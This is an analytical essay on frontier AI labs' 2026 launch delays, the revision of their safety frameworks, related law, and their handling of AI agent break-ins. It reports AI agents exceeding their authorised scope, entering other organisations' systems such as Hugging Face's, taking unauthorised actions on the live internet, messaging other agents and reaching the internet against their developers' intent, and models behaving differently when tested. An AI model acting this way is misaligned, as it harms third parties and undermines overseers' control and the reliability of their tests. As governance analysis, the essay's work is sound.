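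The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits the optimists' prediction best. OpenAI had planned to launch the model, its new flagship, in October 2026. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI halted the rollout even though its competitor Anthropic had gained ground by launching Opus 5.5 six days earlier.

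There are two reasons to be cautious in interpreting this episode. An agent that exceeds its instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, since a business that asks it to tidy a database does not want it looking through payroll records. And after the attack on Hugging Face, politicians and regulators were watching OpenAI, so another incident would have been unusually damaging. By late October thezvi was already looking ahead to version 6.2 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which suggests that OpenAI lost one release but kept its place in the market. Still, the episode is hard to reconcile with the critics' prediction that labs will keep launch dates fixed and cut testing to meet them.

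Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access to it at first. Argon was still in its evaluation period almost a month later, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the market. Google meanwhile shipped another model in the same family, Gemini 4 Neon. The restriction on Argon is therefore weak evidence of how much Google would sacrifice for safety, because customers who wanted a new Gemini could have one. Mowshowitz also doubted that Argon was a match for Opus 5.5, and a company loses less by holding back a model that would not have taken the lead.

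### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei described several measures that press reports sometimes merged. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model for six weeks. The six weeks in fact apply to the start of training for the next model, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* makes clear. The measures that bear on launches and training are:

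- a hold on the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers;
- a delay in making one frontier model fully available to Anthropic's own staff, while the company tested it further and strengthened its monitoring;
- a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in *pretraining*, the next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data;
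- a 14-day wait, after training any model that advances the frontier, before using it in research to make future models more capable.

The hold on releases is the most relevant to launch dates. Amodei wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, and that the hold had pushed back some launches. He did not name the models or give their original dates, which makes the hold less informative. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay, but customers cannot tell whether these were among the delayed models or whether Anthropic was holding back something more capable.

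The restriction on internal use may matter more than it appears to, because delaying only the public launch does not prevent accidents during testing, such as the break-ins of 2026. Anthropic also gave up something useful, because its engineers rely on new models in their work. But Amodei did not say how long the restriction lasted or how many employees it affected.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes how Anthropic was using the extra time before pretraining. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, to make it harder for hackers to steal the weights, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also planned to assess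 whether major changes to its training methods would make a model harder to monitor.

This is a better sign than the length of the delay. People moved to security work are not improving the next model's test scores, and a plan with named tasks gives employees and outside evaluators something to check the results against. Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet set criteria before it could return to its old job. Anthropic will extend the current delay if it is not satisfied with its progress, but it has published no comparable criteria for January.

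*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) traces the training pauses to the break-ins, but the pretraining delay did not follow a particular incident. If that is right, the delay comes closer to error avoidance than the other cases do, just as an airline deserves more credit for improving its maintenance before a crash than after one. However, Anthropic had disclosed its own break-ins only four months earlier, so the delay could have been a response to that summer's events as a whole.

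### Who can verify the delay

Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can check any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The best evidence is Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, a month before the essay. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new frontier model, to strengthen protection against theft of the weights. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits and penalties, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved a date.

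The two accounts give somewhat different reasons, with the prospectus citing theft and the November essay adding better alignment. Anthropic may have expanded the work in the month between them, or it may have realized that a delay made for commercial security could also be presented as good safety policy. Protecting the weights serves both safety and commercial purposes, because a thief could remove a model's safeguards or sell a competitor the product of a very expensive training run.

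METR's embedded team could in principle reveal more than the prospectus does. If its members have access to the relevant records, they could report when pretraining started and whether the promised security work was complete by then. That would answer much of Tech Trenches' objection.

The 14-day wait is harder to audit because it depends on the purpose of the research. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt. If an engineer uses a new model to write software that speeds up experiments for both a safety team and a capabilities team, someone at Anthropic has to decide whether this breaks the rule. The essay suggests that an outside evaluator could judge such cases under a future law, but Tech Trenches points out that the essay does not say who checks them now or whether Anthropic will publish a record.

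The wait is also short, at 14 days. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter of what he considers appropriate for the industry. If a new model let researchers work 20 per cent faster, Anthropic would lose the equivalent of 2.8 days' work by waiting. The rule applies to research, not sales, so by itself it need not delay a launch. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei presents the wait as an experiment and a small first step, which seems fair.

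### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic's draft prospectus describes the pressure to launch in unusual detail. In the draft, which Reuters reviewed, the company wrote that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue, and that staying at the frontier means releasing them in a "continuous and overlapping cadence" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). More than 80 per cent of the previous quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so the company could not rely on last year's models for long.

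Anthropic has also committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, which it must pay whatever its revenue turns out to be. Airlines have a similar problem with leased aircraft, which cost money even on the ground. Such fixed costs make every idle week more expensive, and Anthropic's will grow as the company does.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. As a rough estimate, if the next model would raise revenue by a tenth and the pretraining delay makes it six weeks late, Anthropic would lose about $775 million, less than 5 per cent of one quarter's revenue. The loss would be larger if a competitor launched first and customers stayed with it, and smaller if the computers intended for pretraining served paying customers instead or if Anthropic would have had to do the security work later anyway.

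Anthropic could afford the delay, though it was not trivial. The company had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. According to thezvi, it also had clearly the best model on the market by late October, and waiting is less risky for the leader than for a company that is behind. But quarterly revenue growth had slowed from 145 per cent to 45 per cent, which would have tempted many companies to hurry before a stock market listing. Anthropic had already shipped Opus 5.5, and it shipped Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. The model it postponed could not have earned anything until well into 2027.

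Ordinary shareholders will find it hard to make Anthropic hurry its launches. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the directors. This gives Anthropic's leaders more freedom to delay a launch than the chief executive of an ordinary listed company. But it does not oblige them to delay, and they are also the people who most want to stay in the lead.

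Other parts of the prospectus support the critics. Mowshowitz concluded from it that Anthropic would slow its progress substantially only if the whole industry did. He also thought the document played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The November delay is a small exception, since Anthropic did not wait for its competitors to do the same. In a later issue of thezvi, he judged that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing against its near-term interests, and that circumstances have occasionally forced its decisions.

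The prospectus also shows how little certainty a delay can add. Anthropic says that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that it will recognise every capability it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning that some capabilities may be discovered only after deployment. Models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently, which Anthropic calls a significant limitation. If a model behaves well only under observation, running the same tests for another six weeks will mostly show more good behaviour. The company may need to develop new tests, which is harder to schedule than repairing a filter.

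Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* highlights another warning, that models may improve too quickly for Anthropic to put adequate safety measures in place. If so, a delay of fixed length becomes less useful over time. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. At that rate, a six-week delay in 2026 holds back about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year earlier, but safeguard designers get only six weeks to work, unless AI speeds up their work too.

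The 2026 cases differ most in what customers could still buy and in how easily outsiders can check the restriction.

| Measure | What the company gave up | What customers could still buy | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release of Mythos | General sales for about four months, and part of a lead | Anthropic's less capable models | The restriction, but not the size of the lead |
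| Cyber limits on GPT-6 Astra | Sales of advanced hacking abilities | Almost everything else Astra can do | The model's refusals |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | A flagship launch in October | GPT-6 Astra | The missed launch, but not the test results |
| Restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon | Wider sales at launch | Gemini 4 Neon | The restriction |
| Anthropic's hold on general releases | Unstated delays to unnamed models | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Very little |
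| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks' progress on the next model | All current models | The disclosure in the prospectus |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Perhaps a few days' research per model | All current models | Nothing yet |

### Whether practice has changed since 2025

Developers were holding models back long before 2026. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Amodei has said that Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it, partly because it feared starting a race. GPT-4o was a mixed case. OpenAI launched the model in May 2024 but postponed its new voice feature the following month, partly to improve the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content.

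In July 2025, Altman also postponed OpenAI's first open-weight language model in years because the company wanted more safety tests. OpenAI released it on 5 August, after a delay of only a few weeks. The model was not OpenAI's main product, but the company was cautious about the one release it could not roll back. That same year, it gave some testers of o3 less than a week to do their work.

The products held back in 2026 were more important than those in earlier years. Anthropic restricted its most capable model and OpenAI cancelled the launch of a flagship, while each had a close competitor. The companies also became more willing to announce that they were slowing down. But they kept releasing other products steadily, and Axios observed in September that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

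Most of the reasons concerned a short list of extreme dangers. Mythos and Astra were too good at hacking, GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority, and Anthropic wanted better filters against misuse and better protection for its weights. Companies have tests for some of these dangers, and governments worry about them. This roughly fits the intermediate view, but it also shows that developers will act on some rare and irreversible dangers before customers complain.

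OpenAI's "adult mode", which would have let ChatGPT write erotica for verified adults, is a partial exception. OpenAI had promised it from December 2025 but postponed it, and the Financial Times reported in March 2026 that the company had shelved it indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns. Companies evidently do sometimes hold back products to protect users' wellbeing or their own reputation, even when there is no prospect of catastrophe. But OpenAI was also dropping other side projects to concentrate on its main business, and it had less to lose by shelving an erotic chatbot than a flagship model.

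The hardest safety concern for a developer to act on is one that nobody can yet measure. After the sycophantic update of April 2025, OpenAI promised to let its testers' impressions block a launch even when the metrics looked good. GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show whether OpenAI has kept that promise, because the model had reportedly failed internal tests. Better evidence would be a flagship model that passed its tests but missed its launch date because a few experienced people thought something was slightly off.

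## Whether written safety commitments hold

Companies usually decide case by case whether to hold back a model. A safety framework is a promise that should settle part of that decision in advance. It matters most when it is hardest to keep, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to change it. Developers can revise their frameworks at any time, so the wording and dates of the revisions are better evidence of whether the commitments hold than the original promises are.

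### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy limited its commitments to catastrophic risks, such as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Anthropic, 2023). It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, Anthropic said that perhaps its most notable commitment was to pause the training of larger models, or delay their release, whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for their level.

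Anthropic first made a major revision to its policy in October 2024, after reviewing its own compliance. Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls in its log of every version. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Tests in one field were not designed to establish the required safety margin, and Anthropic had replaced an autonomy test without updating the policy. Few outsiders would have noticed a three-day delay, so publishing it is good evidence of honest error reporting. But Anthropic responded to three of the four shortfalls by changing the policy. For example, it allowed itself six months between rounds of tests instead of three because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. That reason is sensible, but a company that simply found the rule inconvenient could have given it too.

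The same revision replaced a threshold for autonomous models, which would have triggered stricter safeguards, with a "checkpoint" that triggered more tests. It also added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research. In March 2025 Anthropic added another, for models that could help moderately well-funded state weapons programmes.

### The footnote of May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still began with a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but on 14 May 2025 the company changed a footnote to narrow what counted as adequate. The footnote concerned the ASL-3 Security Standard, which sets how well the company must protect a model's weights from theft. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders, so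 the standard no longer covered a skilled engineer with no government ties who tried to sell the weights.

Eight days later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic applied the standard because it could no longer rule out that the model needed it.

Anthropic called the change minor and recorded it publicly. The previous October, it had also described plans for controls on insiders, such as limiting each employee's access, so it was not ignoring the danger. Perhaps its security staff had concluded they could not honestly promise to stop a determined colleague. In that case, Anthropic could have delayed the launch, or launched the model and admitted that it fell short of the standard. Instead it changed the standard, which let it claim full compliance on launch day.

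### Version 3.0

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unconditional promise to pause. For each dangerous capability, version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the safeguards the company itself plans in one column and those it recommends for the whole industry in another. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's own plan differs most from the industry recommendation for models that could dramatically accelerate AI research. The recommendation is for developers to make a strong argument that even users backed by the most powerful states could not cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing the model. Anthropic expects this to require roughly SL4, a demanding security level defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, complete logs of important development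 work, better tests of its models and safeguards, and published reports, but it does not make any of these a condition for continuing to train or release models.

Anthropic's reason is that a careful developer that paused alone would let the least careful ones set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but wanted to prepare for it.

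The argument is reasonable for one company and bad for an industry, because every developer can use it. If five companies would all prefer a general pause, but each believes that pausing alone makes the world more dangerous, none of them pauses. Anthropic recognises the problem and offers two conditional promises:

- If it has a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead.
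- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until it matches them.

The leading American developers are too close together for the first condition to apply often. The second condition requires good evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were five competitors, and Anthropic had an independent 80 per cent chance of getting good evidence about each, it would have good evidence about all five only about a third of the time. One secretive or careless competitor would therefore release Anthropic from the promise.

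Version 3.0 also added duties. Anthropic must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it calls "not hard commitments" and will grade in public. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that covers its public models and the riskiest internal ones, and explains whether their benefits justify the risks. If competitors' conduct is a major part of the justification, Anthropic's board and the trust that elects most of its directors must approve the report. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information important for judging the risk.

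These additions have produced information that critics can use. METR, for example, was able to examine the August report and conclude that it understated Anthropic's acceleration. The Roadmap has been tested less. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two goals, starting some research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. It had not yet shown that it would meet a goal that required giving up a launch.

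Later versions changed less. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought appropriate, and gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May, it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. When the company delayed pretraining that November, it therefore went further than anything it had clearly promised. A company can continue to act responsibly after weakening its rules, but outsiders then have to rely on the people in charge.

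### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI made its largest revision on 15 April 2025. Under the original framework, from December 2023, it would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) abolished the low and medium levels and kept two:

- A *High* model significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI may release it once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.
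- A *Critical* model creates a new kind of danger, and needs such safeguards even while OpenAI is still developing it.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the update as a sharper focus with stronger requirements. This is partly fair, since the new text describes the necessary safeguards in much more detail. But it also makes release depend more openly on managers' judgement of what is sufficient.

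The most disputed addition concerned competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The text is narrower. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own requirements, but only if

- doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
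- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment, and
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

The last condition stops two companies with the same clause from taking turns to undercut each other, since neither may lower its safeguards to the other's level. It gives less protection against a third company that has no such clause. If that company releases a model with no safeguards, even a weak filter is more protective and so meets the condition. The first condition becomes easier to meet as the industry gets less safe, because a second dangerous model adds little risk once the first is widely available.

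Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. After Anthropic's version 3.0, all three leading American developers had made some safety promises conditional on what their competitors do. Companies copied the practice of publishing a framework, as Amodei's race to the top predicts, but the frameworks also came to contain similar ways out of their commitments.

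OpenAI's revision also dropped persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks. To qualify, a danger now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A severe danger is one that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that its rules on model behaviour and political use would cover it instead.

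The sycophantic update to GPT-4o followed nine days later. The old persuasion category might not have caught it, but the new criteria exclude this kind of harm because it was spread thinly over a very large number of users. Google did the opposite that September and added harmful manipulation to its framework. The two companies had access to much the same research, so neither decision followed from the research alone.

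### When a model reached the Critical level

In 2026 a model finally tested the strictest part of OpenAI's framework. The 2025 text required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. The order of events was different:

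- On 7 August OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capability.
- On 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced that it would revise the framework. It gave its agents' attack on Hugging Face and the findings about Astra as reasons.
- On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it classed Astra as Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient under the existing framework.
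- On 3 September it released the model, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records.
- On 29 September it published guidelines for one stage of training and said it was still working on a framework to codify its practices, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as already under way in August, but OpenAI released its first Critical model before the rewrite was finished, under rules it had already called too narrow. This did not break OpenAI's word, because it had stated an expectation rather than made a promise.

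It is harder to say whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt. The company paused many of Astra's training runs and evaluations but continued others that met new requirements for isolation and monitoring. That was allowed if those requirements were the safeguards the framework called for, but if it called for a general standard for Critical models, OpenAI should have written that standard first. The framework leaves the final decision to OpenAI's leadership.

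Even so, this is the best evidence that a written threshold can constrain a developer. OpenAI had defined the Critical level 16 months earlier. It could have argued that Astra fell just short, and few outsiders could have contradicted it. Instead it announced the finding, delayed parts of the model's development and restricted its most dangerous abilities. It estimated that the new monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI did not invoke the clause about competitors, and claimed that Astra's safeguards were good enough in themselves.

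In the September guidelines, OpenAI called *safety cases* an "aspirational north star". These are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and OpenAI doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards in research, internal use and public release.

### Independent scores

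Comparing texts shows how promises change, but not whether companies keep them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) examines whether sixteen companies kept the eight commitments they made to the Biden administration, beginning in July 2023. It scores each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on those commitments.

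OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, while the average was just over 50 per cent. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent. A company that protects its weights well but keeps the details secret would also score zero, so the figures measure public accountability better than security. They are still useful, because people outside a company cannot rely on a promise if they cannot check whether it has been kept.

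The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, had independent experts grade eight companies for the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. The grades covered 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. No company did better than a D on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of systems more capable than people. The grades depend on how strict the panel is, and critics can fairly point to the institute's campaigning. The ranking is more informative than the grades themselves. It shows a wide gap between the three leaders and companies such as xAI and Meta, so a single label for the whole industry hides large differences. Both studies also predate Anthropic's version 3.0 and the release of Astra.

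### Learning or retreat

Defenders of the revisions say that nobody could have written good rules in 2023 for the models of 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic rejects the idea that the policy ever bound the company irrevocably. He points out that Anthropic could always revise it, and that the text had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, considers honesty about constraints better than promises that a company will not keep, but thinks the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how competitors respond.

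This honesty is valuable, because if Anthropic would not have paused alone, the old promise gave the public false comfort. But critics, who do not accuse Anthropic of lying, argue that a promise to pause is meant for the moment when pausing looks unwise to the company, and is worth little if the company can withdraw it as that moment approaches. The revision is also hard to reconcile with a commitment that Anthropic and other developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their chosen thresholds, and the agreement made no exception for cases where competitors were careless.

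Barkett and colleagues proposed comparing the dates of revisions with rivals' launches and safety findings. A simpler test is whether the revision loosened a rule that was about to burden the company. A company that launches an important model every 60 days would make about 23 per cent of its revisions in the 14 days before a launch even if it chose the dates at random, so the timing is suspicious only if the old rule would have affected that launch.

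| Revision | Main change | Was the old rule about to bind? | More consistent with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Longer test intervals, one threshold weakened, one added | Partly: the company had just missed a test deadline | Learning, with some relief |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | More thresholds and detail | No rule loosened | Learning |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Clause about competitors, persuasion dropped, safeguards described in detail | Partly: OpenAI expected riskier models soon | Both |
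| Anthropic, May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders excluded from a security standard | Yes: the standard applied to a launch eight days later | Retreat |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Harmful manipulation added | No rule loosened | Learning |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Unconditional pause dropped, regular reports added | Probably soon, though not yet | Retreat on pausing, learning on disclosure |
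| Anthropic, April 2026 | More power for the trust | No rule loosened | Learning |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | New definition of a weapons threshold | Possibly: Mythos was weeks from general release | Unclear |
| OpenAI, announced August 2026 | Broader framework promised | The old rule had already taken effect | Learning, until the new text appears |

The February 2026 entry depends on how close Anthropic was to a threshold that would have forced it to stop. Two weeks before version 3.0, the company wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its first threshold for automated AI research, but that ruling this out was "increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would mainly have required a written argument about the risks of misaligned models, and Anthropic was already publishing something similar. The more demanding requirements, including stronger protection against theft, came with later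 thresholds. Anthropic could therefore foresee a pause, but none was due that month. The May 2026 case would be easier to judge if an outsider tested Mythos against both the old and new definitions.

The rules that companies loosened were mostly about protecting model weights, pausing and competing, and these can delay a developer by months. They tightened rules on reports, definitions and governance, which take staff time. This is roughly the pattern to expect if the intermediate view is right. OpenAI's conduct over Astra is the main exception, and it came when politicians and regulators were already watching the company closely.

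### What companies cannot revise

Voluntary frameworks have also served as models for legislation. GovAI counts 11 other companies that adopted one after Anthropic, and traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and part of the EU's AI Act to them. Illinois' SB 315 adds another state law on frontier AI. These are the main rules whose contents are settled:

| Measure | Status | Main duties for the largest developers | Highest penalty |
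|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models by launch, and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect models against theft | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
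| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |

The European penalty is likely to deter developers far more than California's. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns California's $1 million in about eight minutes, whereas the European fine of 3 per cent of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. Even a one-in-ten chance of that fine would outweigh the $150 million that the developer in the earlier illustration gained by launching a month early. California's fines would have the same effect only after a very large number of violations, although a lawsuit by the state's attorney general would also bring bad publicity. The European Commission can also demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is the nearest thing to the FAA's power to ground an aircraft, but the Commission has had it for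 only a few months, and developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

SB 53 comes closest to solving the problem of revisable promises. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published framework, and it must publish and justify any material change to that framework within 30 days. But the company still decides how much to promise, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents for the law. Anthropic states in version 3.0 that it addresses the law's requirements in separate compliance frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a similar document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes its aim as meeting "baseline legal requirements".

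Mowshowitz complains in thezvi that Anthropic will make one submission for the law and another "for real". An innocent explanation is that a company that faces fines for breaking its framework will promise only what it is sure it can deliver there, and may be more candid and ambitious elsewhere. But this leaves the promises discussed above mostly voluntary. SB 53 still prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer can't safely claim to follow a voluntary policy that it has abandoned.

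Aviation companies also try to change rules that are about to bind them. In 2020 Congress required modern cockpit alerts on aircraft certified after December 2022. Boeing could not certify two versions of the 737 MAX in time, and Congress removed the deadline that month in exchange for other safety improvements. Whether or not Boeing deserved the exemption, it had to persuade elected legislators in public. An AI developer that wants to relax its own safety framework needs the agreement of its leaders and perhaps its board.

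Nobody can take a company to court for ignoring the White House accord, though it may help a safety team persuade its managers to appoint an auditor. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. In his November essay, Amodei credited it with advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

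### Anthropic and state law

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, but the draft federal bill it circulated a year later might have overridden parts of it. Politico reported on the draft on 16 October 2026, and the full text became public three days later. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have replaced state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting with federal law. Within days, an Anthropic policy official said on X that the company would update that part of the text.

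In his November essay, Amodei took a different position. He wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further "in most areas". He also opposed any weakening of *tort liability*, the right of injured people to sue. Under his approach, a developer that complied with AI legislation would still have to pay for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care.

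A single national standard has advantages, since a developer releases the same model in every state, and airlines do not follow 50 sets of airworthiness rules. But the draft would have replaced existing state duties with a federal power much weaker than the FAA's. Anthropic changed its position after the draft leaked, which supports the case for outside scrutiny but does not show what the company would have asked for if the draft had stayed private. Amodei's essay offers principles, not a bill, and its phrase "in most areas" would still allow considerable pre-emption.

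## How the companies handled the agent break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had to acknowledge that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. These cases are a more direct check on Perrow's third condition, information on errors, than written commitments, which cover dangers that a company expects. For most of the cases, we can compare when the break-in happened, when the developer found out and when it told the public.

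### Who noticed, and when

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When the developer knew | When the public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 9 days until OpenAI knew, then 1 day |
| OpenAI's agent on the Australian Medicare portal | June | Probably OpenAI, reviewing past activity | Unclear | September | About 3 months in all |
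| Anthropic's models at three organisations | April onwards | Anthropic, reviewing past tests | Between 23 and 30 July | 30 July | About 3 months for the earliest, then a week at most |
| Meta's model | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Between 21 July and 18 September | Unknown |
| Google's Gemini at three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | September, after a press inquiry | About 4 months in all |
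| OpenAI's research model reaches the internet | 20 September | OpenAI | 20 September, judging by the length of its pause | By 25 September | 5 days at most |

Hugging Face noticed the July break-in well before OpenAI did. It cut off the intruders on 13 July, according to the blogger Dubach, and published a notice three days later without knowing whose agents they were. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had also informed law enforcement. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert about its own systems prompted OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July the two companies compared their findings and found that they were probably investigating the same intruders.

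Anthropic began to review transcripts of past tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, and reported three break-ins a week later. Competitors ought to learn from each other's errors in this way. But the earliest break-in dated from April, and Rep. Casar's office pointed out in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught it.

These two companies took a long time to discover the break-ins but told the public quickly once they knew. A reporting deadline does little to shorten the delay before discovery. For incidents serious enough to fall under SB 53, California's 15-day limit starts when the developer discovers the incident, so it never takes effect if the developer isn't looking.

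Google's four-month delay is harder to interpret. Google may have known in May and kept quiet until the Wall Street Journal asked, or it may have found out only in September, in which case its monitoring missed three break-ins all summer. Meta's case has too few firm dates to calculate a delay.

Testing these models is now hazardous in itself, whoever does it. On 4 August UK AISI, a government tester, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which UK AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

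### The warnings before Hugging Face

OpenAI had at least three chances to prevent the July break-in. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet, both of which the company had meant to block. That was 46 days before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.

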